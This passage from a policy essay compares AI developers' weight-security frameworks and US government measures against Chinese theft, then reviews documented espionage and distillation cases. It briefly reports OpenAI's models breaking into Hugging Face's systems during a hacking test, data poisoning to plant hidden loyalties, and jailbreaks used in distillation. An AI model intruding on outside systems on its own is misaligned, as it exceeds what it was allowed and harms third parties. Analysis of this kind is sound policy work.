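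The policy also commits Anthropic to delay in some cases when it is ahead. If it has or will soon have a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic would thus use its lead to be more cautious, as safety advocates hope. The commitment lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. A theft could therefore end the commitment, although Anthropic does not point this out. If a Chinese developer obtained the model, Anthropic would lose its lead and no longer have to wait. People who care about this commitment therefore have their own reason to want security against states.

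### Google's levels and the rest of the field

In February 2025, Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind (2025), recommended a security level from RAND's scale for each of its thresholds and described these levels as the minimum that the whole field should apply. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) recommended SL2 for a model that could give serious help with weapons or cyberattacks and SL3 for one that substantially accelerated AI development. The highest recommendation, SL4, applied to a model that could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, according to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*.

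In April 2026 Google raised its security level for misuse involving biological weapons and cyberattacks. According to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the new requirement is "Security Level 2+", which adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state actors to RAND's SL2. This is somewhat higher than before but still below the level designed for defense against states. Google recommends protection against states only for models that automate research, whereas Anthropic also recommends it for models that could help design new weapons.

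The security levels are recommendations, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) allows two exceptions. Google may judge lower security adequate if it matches or exceeds what other developers apply to models with similar abilities or risks. It may also decide that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks. Google wrote the second exception for safety purposes, and it can make sense when a model's dangers are small or when similar models are already public. But open release undermines the American lead, because China can download the weights.

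Google also openly weighs security against other goals. It describes proportionality as central to its decisions and speaks of "balancing safety with innovation", just as Google DeepMind wrote in 2025 of balancing risk against access and innovation. Google can therefore treat the slowdown caused by strict security as a reason for less security, without considering how a Chinese theft would harm the United States.

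Its other argument is that some protections achieve much less unless every relevant organization adopts them. This argument is strongest for SL4. If one company secures a model that can automate AI research but another leaves an equally capable model poorly guarded, dangerous people can obtain the second model, and the first company has slowed itself down for little benefit.

The same argument holds for the lead. Suppose, for illustration, that three American companies have models of about the same quality, and that each has a 20% chance of losing its weights to China in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance that China gets at least one model is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. If one company perfects its security, the chance falls to 1 − 0.8², or 36%. The true improvement would probably be smaller, because Chinese intelligence can choose its targets and would put more effort into the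 two less secure companies.

Protecting the American lead requires good security only at every American company near the frontier, while safety also requires it of Chinese developers and anyone else with a dangerous model. The American companies are an easier group to organize, but no company can organize them by writing a policy for itself.

### OpenAI's unnamed attackers

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) sets two thresholds in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model at the High threshold needs the security controls listed in an appendix, such as layered defenses, strictly limited access, encryption, approval by several people for changes to critical systems, round-the-clock monitoring and independent audits. OpenAI intends these to protect against "external and internal adversaries", a phrase that includes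 every attacker and does not specify any. A reader therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI means to stop a criminal gang or the Chinese Ministry of State Security, or what would count as falling short.

OpenAI's framework required it to halt development at the Critical threshold until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had not yet defined that standard and expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the threshold. In August 2026, before making that update, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities in its upcoming model Astra. It said it was introducing stricter controls, including enhanced protection and encryption of the weights, and pausing any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet them.

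Eleven days later, OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* described this as a rewrite of the company's main security document. OpenAI had apparently not published a new version by early December. On September 1, it confirmed the Critical designation under the old version in *Path to Astra* (2026). It had restarted its largest training run four days earlier under new security requirements.

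Most of the new controls are meant to contain the model itself. OpenAI tightened them after its models, during a test of their hacking ability, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It isolated the programs that run code written by its models, cut risky work off from the internet, and reduced standing access rights. Its September account lists two routes to serious harm that its safeguards must block: malicious people using Astra, and Astra taking unauthorized actions on its own. The account does not list theft of the weights as a separate route, although a thief would be a malicious user whom none of OpenAI's filters could stop.

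Still, a network that a skilled AI system cannot escape is also harder to smuggle weights out of. This may be the most useful overlap between safety and protecting the American lead in any company's recent practice, and OpenAI arrived at it without referring to China. The company also said the work had caused great cost and delays to its frontier research.

OpenAI also published a *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to show how it complies with California's law and the European Union's code of practice. The security chapter covers encryption of unreleased weights, limits on how employees can query them, screening and monitoring of staff and contractors, and outside testing. The emphasis on unreleased weights fits Covino and Delaney's argument that China would gain most from stealing these. Here too, OpenAI does not specify which attackers its controls should stop, and it mentions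 neither foreign intelligence services nor China.

The Preparedness Framework allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. To do so, OpenAI must confirm that this has happened, judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than the competitor. This is stricter than Google's exception, under which matching a competitor can be enough.

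### Other developers and the law

Four other large companies published shorter rules in 2025. Meta's February version restricted access to models at its highest risk level to a small number of experts and promised to protect them against theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. Microsoft's rules, published the same month, aimed to protect high-risk models against most cybercrime groups and insiders, and acknowledged that security for still riskier models needed more work. Amazon promised to prevent unauthorized access to the weights of models that crossed its thresholds, relying largely on protections already built for its cloud business. In August, Elon Musk's xAI set a standard of stopping motivated non-state attackers. None of the four companies promised in these versions to keep out foreign intelligence services.

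The law sets almost no minimum level of security. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorized transfer by people inside or outside the company. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice must state which attackers their security is meant to stop, and the list must include insiders and non-state outsiders. METR (2025) published a framework template based on both sets of rules, but said it did not believe the template reduced risks to acceptable levels. Neither set of rules is meant to protect the American lead, and the European Union has no obvious reason to protect it.

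### Security for a lead

The table sets out the rules of the three developers with the most detailed texts.

| Policy | Trigger | Security required | Attackers covered or left out | States and competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2, ASL-3 | Helps people with basic training make weapons, or automates an entry-level researcher | High protection against most attackers | Covers criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and untargeted state hacking; leaves out targeted state operations and insiders with access to weights | May lower requirements if another developer does not match them |
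| Anthropic, version 2.2, ASL-4 | Dramatically accelerates AI progress | At least ASL-4, not yet specified | Covers state-level adversaries | Same exception |
| Anthropic, version 3.4, own plan | The same weapons threshold; automated AI research | ASL-3 or better; research into stronger security | No promise to stop targeted state operations | Will delay while clearly in the lead |
| Anthropic, version 3.4, advice to the industry | Replaces scarce weapons experts; automated AI research | Roughly SL4 | Includes state-backed groups; leaves out members of a shared safety regime | Cannot commit to it alone |
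| Google, version 3.1, misuse | Serious help with weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation | SL2+ | Adds insiders and well-resourced non-state groups to SL2 | May match other developers; balances safety with innovation |
| Google, version 3.0, AI research | Accelerates AI development; fully automates an AI research team | SL3; SL4 | As in RAND's scale | Effective only if the whole field adopts it |
| OpenAI, version 2, High | Significantly increases an existing risk | A list of controls | External and internal adversaries, not specified | May adjust if a competitor lacks safeguards |
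| OpenAI, version 2, Critical | Creates a new kind of risk | Halt until OpenAI has specified a standard | Not specified | Same exception |

These policies repeatedly mention competition, but nearly always as a reason to require less security. Anthropic cannot commit to SL4 because others might not follow, Google may accept the level of security that other companies adopt, and OpenAI may lower its requirements partway toward those of a careless competitor. None of these rules requires a company to raise its security because a competitor in China would benefit from a theft.

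A rule for protecting the lead would instead depend on how far ahead a model is, applying, for example, when no Chinese developer is within three months of matching it. It would apply from the moment the weights existed. It would require the strongest security while the model was new and could relax as Chinese developers caught up, whereas a rule based on danger has to hold for as long as the model is dangerous.

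The difference in triggers matters less now than it did a few years ago. Anthropic has applied its ASL-3 standard since May 2025, OpenAI has treated models as High in cybersecurity since February 2026, and Astra is Critical. The best general models are now dangerous enough to require extra security, so a danger-based rule covers most of what China would want to steal. The main exception is probably a model that a company uses only internally. Google's required assessment of dangerous abilities comes before a new frontier model's first external release. Google may test earlier, but a purely internal model might never reach the required assessment.

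Anthropic's threshold for automated research comes closer to a test of strategic value. The company justifies it by the danger of "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power", which it says could occur in energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. For now, though, Anthropic tests only for AI research, and the threshold is very high. Models would have to replace its entire research and engineering staff at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress would have to double in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. A model could bring China level with the United States long before either condition was met.

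The larger mismatch is in which attackers the frameworks cover. A critic concerned about the race with China needs security against a top state attacker whenever a model is worth stealing. Anthropic's current standard excludes targeted state operations, Google's level for misuse does not extend to state attackers, and OpenAI does not specify which attackers it covers. When Anthropic and Google do recommend protection against states, they recommend SL4. Both do so for a model that largely does AI research by itself, and Anthropic also does so for one that can replace the scarce experts needed to design new biological or chemical weapons. By that stage, China would have had many chances to steal a valuable model.

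The policies offer even less for algorithmic secrets. OpenAI lists model weights, training data and customer data as critical assets, but not training methods. Anthropic's policy protects methods mainly by keeping them out of its published risk reports. In July, Anthropic also stopped giving the complete reports to all regular staff, because some of the contents are too sensitive to share that widely, and it now promises them to at least 200 employees. Restricting access is the right kind of measure for secrets that someone could explain in a conversation, although 200 people is still a lot. General controls on staff and networks also help, but a company could comply fully with any of these frameworks and still lose its best ideas to a competitor.

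Anthropic's early policy committed the company to protecting even its less capable models against distillation. It dropped this commitment in October 2024, on the grounds that those models had not reached a dangerous level. This was correct on safety grounds, since copying a harmless model produces another harmless model. But a rule meant to protect the American lead would have kept the commitment, because Chinese developers can still learn a great deal from a harmless model. In 2026 Anthropic itself named distillation as one of the main reasons Chinese developers had kept up.

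A company can protect its models more strictly than its framework requires. Google notes that its framework addresses only severe risks and that other considerations may lead it to adopt stricter protections. Every developer has a commercial reason to do so, because it loses money when a competitor copies its work. But that reason is weaker than the national one. If China stole a model, the company that built it would lose some customers and part of its advantage, while much of the harm would fall on other American companies and the government. A company that considers only its own losses will probably spend less on security than the country would want.

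## What critics of restraint and the US government say about security

If companies spend less on security than the country would want, the government has to pay for the difference or require it. People who defend weight security as the one safety measure everyone can accept expect race-minded critics to support this. But a critic who supports security could mean any of three things:

- security spending, where companies or the government put more money and staff into protecting weights, and nobody has to reach a given level;
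- a security standard, where the government sets a minimum and penalizes developers that miss it;
- a stop rule, where a developer has to halt development until its security is adequate.

The frameworks were effective because they required developers to stop if they could not meet the security standard. Anthropic's older policy, for example, would have required the company to delete a model's weights if it could not secure them. A developer that faces only a fine can pay it and keep training, and may consider the fine cheap if it expects to win the race. A stop rule would delay the developer, but critics concerned with the race object to delay. Someone could therefore want much better security and still reject the part of the frameworks that makes developers provide it.

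### Statements by the critics

The most detailed statement comes from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by veterans of Trump's first administration. Mahmood (2026), in *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, also argues that companies have little incentive of their own to prevent theft, and that the government should step in. In the defense authorization act for 2026, Congress told the Pentagon to develop cybersecurity and physical security standards for AI, but the act set no date for putting them into effect and covered only direct military contractors. Mahmood proposes that Congress direct the Pentagon to impose minimum standards on every AI developer. He also proposes that the National Security Agency (NSA) stage attacks on the companies, and that a law protect employees who report security holes through approved channels.

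This clearly supports a binding security standard, but Mahmood does not specify a level. The level matters because a minimum that every developer can meet could fall well short of what would stop Chinese intelligence.

Mahmood also supports testing models for hidden loyalties, because Chinese operatives might tamper with an American model's training data so that the model secretly works for them. Safety frameworks rarely give this reason for testing. He cites a study in which 250 malicious documents were enough to corrupt a model with 13 billion parameters, and he complains that the Pentagon cannot test for hidden loyalties. Someone worried about models that develop bad goals by accident would want similar tests, so the two camps may agree on testing more than they realize.

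Mahmood's subject is theft and sabotage, and he does not discuss the developers' safety frameworks or whether development should ever halt, so his silence on them is neither agreement nor opposition. He does list slowing American development among the harms that China might inflict, which suggests that he would be reluctant to slow it through regulation.

The position of David Sacks, the former White House adviser, on weight security is less clear. In late May 2026, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026), he wrote on X that "unnecessary regulation is the biggest threat to innovation in America" and that winning the AI race required clearing away hurdles created by state legislatures and "woke" politicians in Washington. The word "unnecessary" leaves room for a security standard, and his estimate that the American lead is six to nine months would give him a reason to fear theft,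 but the post is not enough evidence to count him as a supporter of weight security.

President Trump has resisted new safety rules and said that AI companies should police themselves. In October, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that he had turned down such cooperation despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping. These statements concern safety rules and diplomacy, so the official documents are better evidence of the administration's position on theft.

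One prominent institution that favors racing China explicitly wants the government to impose security requirements on developers. A person can therefore sincerely hold both views, but this example does not show that most people who make the China objection would agree.

### What the official texts require

Official documents describe theft as a problem more often than they require anyone to prevent it. In July 2025, the U.S. government's *2025 AI Action Plan* recommended that the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies work with leading developers to protect AI from hackers and insiders. The recommendations are for federal agencies, so developers can decline the help. The plan also encouraged open-weight models, which anyone can download, including in China.

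On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reports that the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May. The order makes it official policy to protect American intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries", but its operative sections do not require developers to protect it. They mostly address the risk AI poses to other computer systems, by speeding up the defense of government systems and setting up a clearinghouse to find and fix software vulnerabilities.

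For the most capable models, the order creates a voluntary arrangement. The director of the NSA uses classified tests of hacking ability to help decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners. The order attaches cybersecurity and insider-risk requirements to this access, but these protect the model while the government uses it and don't cover the developer's own servers, where the weights are. If the arrangement delays a release, the finished model also spends longer unreleased, which is when it is most worth stealing.

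The order rules out using this section to create a mandatory license or permit for developing or releasing a model, so an agency could not rely on the section to stop a developer with poor security. The government has other powers, and it used one within weeks. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, recounts how the Commerce Department cited undefined national security concerns when it ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models. This directive was far more forceful than anything in the executive order, but it restricted who could use the models and set no standard for guarding the weights.

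The next document was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. Trump and executives of six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) signed it on September 29. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of control:

1. internal monitoring of what models can do and whether they behave as intended;
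2. an internal team that checks the monitoring;
3. an outside auditor;
4. an independent committee of the board of directors.

The monitoring covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems on their own. Mascellino does not list protecting weights from theft among the controls. The accord creates no legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

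In December the companies agreed on deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that by December 31 each company is to form a safety team, hire an auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. The pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline to finish. Jay Clayton, who chairs the task force that agreed the dates, has good reason as director of national intelligence to ask for weight security. A company could include it in its roadmap, but each company sets its own minimum standards.

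A draft law would go further. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat to back a bill that overrode state AI laws. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos led her to support it. The draft is thus a trade in which people who want fewer state rules accept some federal ones.

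According to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary*, a frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish and comply with a framework that covers, among other things, the cybersecurity of its weights. It would also have to hire a licensed auditor to check its compliance and judge whether the framework was adequate. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day, or $365 million a year, which would ruin a company just above the revenue threshold, though the largest companies could afford it. Another section would have Congress's audit office report on whether existing protections for weights are sufficient, a sensible request that suggests lawmakers did not yet know.

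The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) finds that the framework duties closely follow existing laws in California, New York and Illinois, which the federal act would probably override for three years. On weight security, the act's main addition to California's law is that an auditor would judge whether a framework deals adequately with catastrophic risk, which the draft defines by deaths, serious injuries and major property damage. Security that stopped criminals and terrorists but not Chinese intelligence might well pass, because a theft that only let China catch up with the US would not count as a catastrophe under that definition.

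| Text | On protecting weights | Who has to comply | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Agencies should help developers against hackers and insiders | No developer | Recommendations to agencies |
| Defense authorization act for 2026 | Pentagon to develop security standards for AI | Direct military contractors | No date for taking effect |
| Executive order, June 2026 | Protection from theft is a stated aim | No developer | Voluntary access for testing; no authority for mandatory licensing |
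| White House accord, September 2026, with December dates | Not among the controls Mascellino lists | Six signatories | Voluntary |
| Draft Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Published framework must cover it; auditor judges adequacy | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Fines and injunctions if Congress passes it |

### Blocking a release and stopping development

None of these texts requires developers to halt training when security falls short. The draft act might do so indirectly, because developers would have to comply with their own frameworks. If a framework promised such a halt, a developer that kept training would break the law, and an attorney general could ask a court to stop it. But the developer writes the promise and can revise it, as Anthropic did in February. The law would therefore punish a company for failing to halt only if it had promised to. Auditors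 could push back against weak frameworks, though nothing in the summary requires them to insist on a halt.

People who favor restraint ask for more government power than the race-minded critics do, but neither group asks for a stop rule on security. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes letting the government block a model's release if outside testers find unacceptable risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control or automated research. Developers would also have to meet strong security standards for their weights, test their defenses with staged attacks, and work with the government against major threats. OpenAI published a competing proposal the same month. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that it requires a government evaluation before release but doesn't let the evaluator block the model, and that the developer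 may release the model if the evaluation misses its deadline.

Even under Amodei's version, the stricter of the two, a blocked model could still be stolen, and the company could keep using it for its own research. The power to block protects the public from a dangerous product, but it does little to protect the American lead unless the security standard is high enough to do so by itself.

Amodei is also wary of detailed rules. He writes that, in Anthropic's experience with its own framework, requirements that turn out to matter very little can take up 95% of the effort to comply, while the requirements miss the biggest risks. A company can then rewrite its own policy much more easily than Congress can rewrite a law. This is an argument for a standard that specifies which attackers to stop and leaves the methods to the developer, as Anthropic's policy has done since October 2024.

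The Institute for Progress, a think tank, is more cautious than Amodei about compelling companies. It recommends that the government write security guidelines for industry, aimed at SL4 or SL5, and build a prototype facility to which a company could move very sensitive weights if necessary. It lists this among the ways to extend the American lead, alongside tighter chip controls and measures against distillation. It wants a longer lead partly because the government and companies could then more easily justify managing risks carefully. It also supports "pacing" automated AI research. The government would give companies incentives to move staff and chips to safer work once research passes a threshold of severe risk, rather than in response to poor security.

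On security, the think tank focused on the race with China is stricter than the one that takes pacing seriously. Mahmood would have the Pentagon impose standards on every developer, while the Institute for Progress would offer guidelines. The camps seem to divide over whether the government may block a model because of what it can do.

A stop rule can be compatible with the China objection. Suppose a developer has to halt completely for two months to install better protection, and that a theft would permanently erase a seven-month lead. The halt preserves more lead than it loses if it cuts the chance of theft by more than 29 percentage points (two divided by seven). A critic who believes that Chinese intelligence can take almost any model it wants should find that attractive. If a stolen model soon goes out of date, so that a theft shortens the lead by only about two months on average, the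 same halt breaks even only if theft was otherwise certain and the halt prevents it.

The difficulty with a stop rule is choosing which security level to require. If SL5 is still out of reach, requiring it would ban frontier development indefinitely. Race-minded critics would reject that, and so would Amodei, who opposes a complete halt. A rule tied to SL3 or SL4 is easier to accept, but it might not protect model weights from China's best effort to steal them.

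### Objections to more security

Some people who want America to win think that locking up weights is the wrong approach. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a July letter that Microsoft (2026) also published, argues that leadership depends more on a strong, open ecosystem that spreads through every sector of the economy than on any one frontier model. Companies can inspect, modify and run open-weight models on their own machines. Nvidia has a commercial interest in this, since everyone who runs a model needs chips. But Axios reported in June that China's embrace of open models could make its technology more attractive around the world, particularly to companies that find American frontier models too expensive. If the contest is over whose models the world uses, a stolen model hurts America less than the months of lead would suggest, and a model that nobody outside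 the company can download may hurt it more.

A developer can guard some weights and release others. It can keep its newest model secure for a year and then publish it, or publish smaller models from the start. But a government security standard for all developers, as Mahmood proposes, would conflict with open release, because a company that posts its weights online cannot also protect them from theft. The standard would need an exception for deliberate release. Lawmakers would then have to decide which models are too valuable or too dangerous to publish, and they could easily disagree about this even if they agreed about theft.

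Other critics object to the secrecy of the government's voluntary testing framework. The government completed the framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had still not published it. A coalition letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) urged Trump to release it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports Trahan's argument that AI oversight belongs in a civilian agency where people can question it, and should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus". The Center for American Progress goes further, calling the administration's system de facto licensing despite the clause in the executive order, and warning of unprecedented executive power over frontier models.

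These objections concern model testing and apply only partly to weight security. An agency has good reason to hide the details of a company's defenses, because a thief could use them, but much less reason to hide the level of protection it requires or who checks it. RAND published an entire scale of protection levels without obvious harm. The draft act strikes a reasonable compromise by letting companies redact their public documents for security reasons while requiring them to show the auditor the originals.

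The worry about concentrated power is harder to answer. Security that hides a company's best model from China also hides it from almost everyone else. The Institute for Progress warns that automated research could widen the gap between the models a company uses internally and those the public can use, which could give the company great economic power or an advantage in hacking and persuasion. Strong security would make that gap harder for outsiders to notice. If the government can block models, Amodei wants that power limited to four specific risks, with protections against political favoritism. The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic, which did not define the department's concerns, is a fair example of what such protections should prevent.

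Mahmood sees a "tremendous insider threat" in unvetted foreign nationals at American AI companies. He cites an estimate that about 38% of the top researchers at these companies earned their first degrees in China, and a Chinese law that requires citizens to cooperate with state intelligence. The threat is real, because a government can put pressure on a person's family. But where someone studied is a poor guide to their citizenship, let alone their loyalty, and some of these researchers have presumably become American citizens.

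Strict vetting could also substantially shorten the lead it is meant to protect. If a quarter of that 38% left or lost their jobs, American companies would lose nearly a tenth of their top researchers. If progress slowed in proportion, the slowdown would be close to the 10% that shortened the lead by 1.2 months a year in the earlier example, though it would be smaller at companies that leave more research to AI. Some of those researchers would go to Chinese companies. Mahmood himself writes that China lacks the chips and the "centralized talent" to rival America's best developers, so driving experienced people back to China would help fix its talent shortage.

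Restricting access to weights avoids most of this. Sella Nevo points out that most work does not require reading a model's full weights, so a company could thoroughly vet a small group, whatever their nationality, and keep everyone else away from the weights. Vetting everyone in the group matters because an American employee with debts or a grudge can steal too. This approach works less well for algorithmic secrets, and a government worried about those will be tempted to exclude people by nationality.

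Some safety advocates object to the China argument itself, because talk of a race may push China into one. Mahmood's brief illustrates the risk. Mahmood treats China's distillation, espionage and possible sabotage as one coordinated campaign and calls on the US government to "go on offense". Mahmood also warns that China might merge its scattered AI companies into a national project. If Chinese officials took this language as American policy, they would have one more reason to merge them.

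Other people want an agreement instead of a race. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes Team Human, a new campaign for an international agreement to slow AI development. Goldstein doubts that China would join a pause because he thinks it is interested in safeguards largely as a way to reduce the American lead. The Institute for Progress nonetheless wants the US government to use its existing talks with China to develop guidelines for rapid AI progress, while protecting model weights at home.

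Security and an agreement are more compatible than the rhetoric suggests. Goldstein quotes Anthropic's warning that whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead, so inspectors would need to watch chips and training runs. But a country that stole a finished model would gain its abilities without a training run for inspectors to find. Each side would therefore need to trust that the other could not steal its models, and American negotiators would have a reason to want China's weights to be well guarded too.

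## Documented theft, espionage and copying of American AI

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, and none appears to have come to light since. The closest case is a May 2026 breach at the French company Mistral AI. The OECD's *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* (2026) describes hackers taking source code and internal repositories, but not weights. Mistral said the breach had not affected its core systems.

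The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that the weights are safe. A developer may not notice that someone has copied its weights. If it does, it may keep quiet to avoid alarming customers and investors. A government that detects a foreign operation may not want to reveal how it did so. Mahmood cites reports that AI companies have discouraged security staff from telling policymakers about major vulnerabilities.

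The absence of any publicly known theft of a frontier model by a state is more reassuring if such thefts usually become public. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a state has stolen a frontier model at least once. If one in five such thefts would have become public by now, the absence of a known case lowers that estimate only to 44%. If four in five would have, the estimate falls to 17%. Nobody knows the true rate, but for a competent intelligence service it is probably closer to one in five.

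Mahmood also relays rumors from a 2025 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, which interviewed employees of American developers. Employees described a running joke that their company was "the leading Chinese AI lab" because China was probably spying on all of it. Insiders reportedly believed that states regularly steal frontier weights. They may know of incidents that their employers never disclosed, but Mahmood gives no date, model or thief, so outsiders cannot check the belief.

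### The Linwei Ding case

The best-documented theft of American AI technology took place at Google and involved chips and software but no weights. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the software engineer Linwei Ding copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to his personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. Around the time he started copying, he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a young Chinese company. By early 2023 he was founding his own company in China, later known as Zhisuan, while still working for Google. He told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and adapting Google's technology. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023 and resigned within two weeks.

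The files mostly described the design of Google's custom AI chips and network cards. They also described the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer, which is closer to an algorithmic secret because a developer needs something like it to train a large model. A Chinese company could use both the hardware designs and the software, although chip designs would not solve China's difficulty in manufacturing advanced chips. When it announced the verdict, the Justice Department described what Ding planned to build but did not claim that he had built it.

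In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven convictions for economic espionage, which requires a connection to a foreign government. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), he found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that he would benefit the Chinese government. Ding had applied to a government talent program in Shanghai and written that he wanted to help China reach the international level in computing power, but he did this in late 2023, months after most of the copying. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

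The theft convictions stand for now, but Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). On September 1 the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution (Business Today, *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup*, 2026). The maximum was ten years for each of the seven counts. A sentence this short is unlikely to deter someone who expects to start a company with what they steal.

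In October the State Department imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) lists them as Zhisuan, the start-up investor MiraclePlus, two of its funds and a business owned by one of the funds. Americans may no longer invest in them or buy significant amounts of their shares or debt. The State Department acted under a 2023 law on trade-secret theft that does not require government involvement, so the sanctions do not contradict the judge's ruling.

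Mahmood wrote in April that Ding had collaborated with Chinese intelligence officers. The Justice Department's summary of the trial mentions no such officers, and the judge later found too little evidence even that Ding intended to help the Chinese government. Mahmood also describes the case of Yanjun Xu, which did have a proven link to the state. Xu, a Chinese intelligence officer, recruited employees of American and French aviation companies from about 2013 to 2018 and coordinated hacking attempts against related firms. A federal jury convicted him in 2021. Nobody has publicly documented a similar years-long operation using both insiders and hackers against an AI developer.

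Whether Ding worked for the Chinese state matters less for the American lead than it did in court, because a private Chinese company that catches up shortens the lead as much as a government laboratory would. The ruling is discouraging for security, because an employee acting alone, without an intelligence service, is about the easiest insider to stop, and Ding still copied files for roughly a year. Google eventually detected and reported the theft, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. But the first public charges came in March 2024, 22 months after the copying began. If a theft of weights took as long to become public, one from early 2025 might only now be reaching a court.

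Ding's method also would not have set off the alarms that protect weights. Even if his 2,000 pages filled 100 megabytes, copying them out at a limit of one megabyte a second would take less than two minutes, while a terabyte of weights would take more than eleven days. Restricting who could read the documents would have helped more.

### Hackers at OpenAI and Microsoft

In early 2023 a hacker broke into an internal OpenAI forum and took details about the design of the company's technology from employees' discussions. The hacker did not reach the systems that held the models, so OpenAI lost algorithmic secrets but no weights. The New York Times revealed the breach in July 2024. OpenAI had told its staff and board but not the public or the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual with no government ties and had taken no customer data. No prosecution is publicly known.

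This case is a good reason to doubt that a lack of public reports means no weights have been stolen. OpenAI knew of the theft but judged it too minor to announce. The public learned of it more than a year later, only because people talked to a newspaper. The company may have been right that the thief was acting alone, but it did not ask the FBI to check.

The other known incidents are less specific. According to Mahmood, OpenAI has reported that a Chinese group called SweetSpecter has tried to get into the company since at least 2024 with phishing emails tailored to individual employees. This is evidence that Chinese hackers want access to OpenAI, but not that they have stolen anything. The *International AI Safety Report* also mentions that intruders got into Microsoft's email systems. Emails can contain algorithmic secrets, plans and passwords, but not terabytes of model weights.

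All the known thefts from American companies involve documents and messages. Documents may be easier to steal than model weights, or anyone capable of taking terabytes from a guarded data center may also be good at hiding it. The public cases fit both explanations equally well.

### Distillation by six Chinese companies

American developers have much better evidence of distillation than of theft, because distillation happens on their own servers, where they can log every question and answer. So distillation may look like the main way China copies American AI partly because it is the most visible.

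In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models. AFP's *US AI giants accuse Chinese rivals of mass data theft* (2026) put the total at 16 million exchanges. Mahmood adds that the companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and that MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could plausibly reach, so individual accounts might not have looked suspicious.

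The US government also made this accusation in April. In a memo to federal agencies, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios described "industrial-scale campaigns" that used proxy accounts to avoid detection and jailbreaks to extract abilities, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

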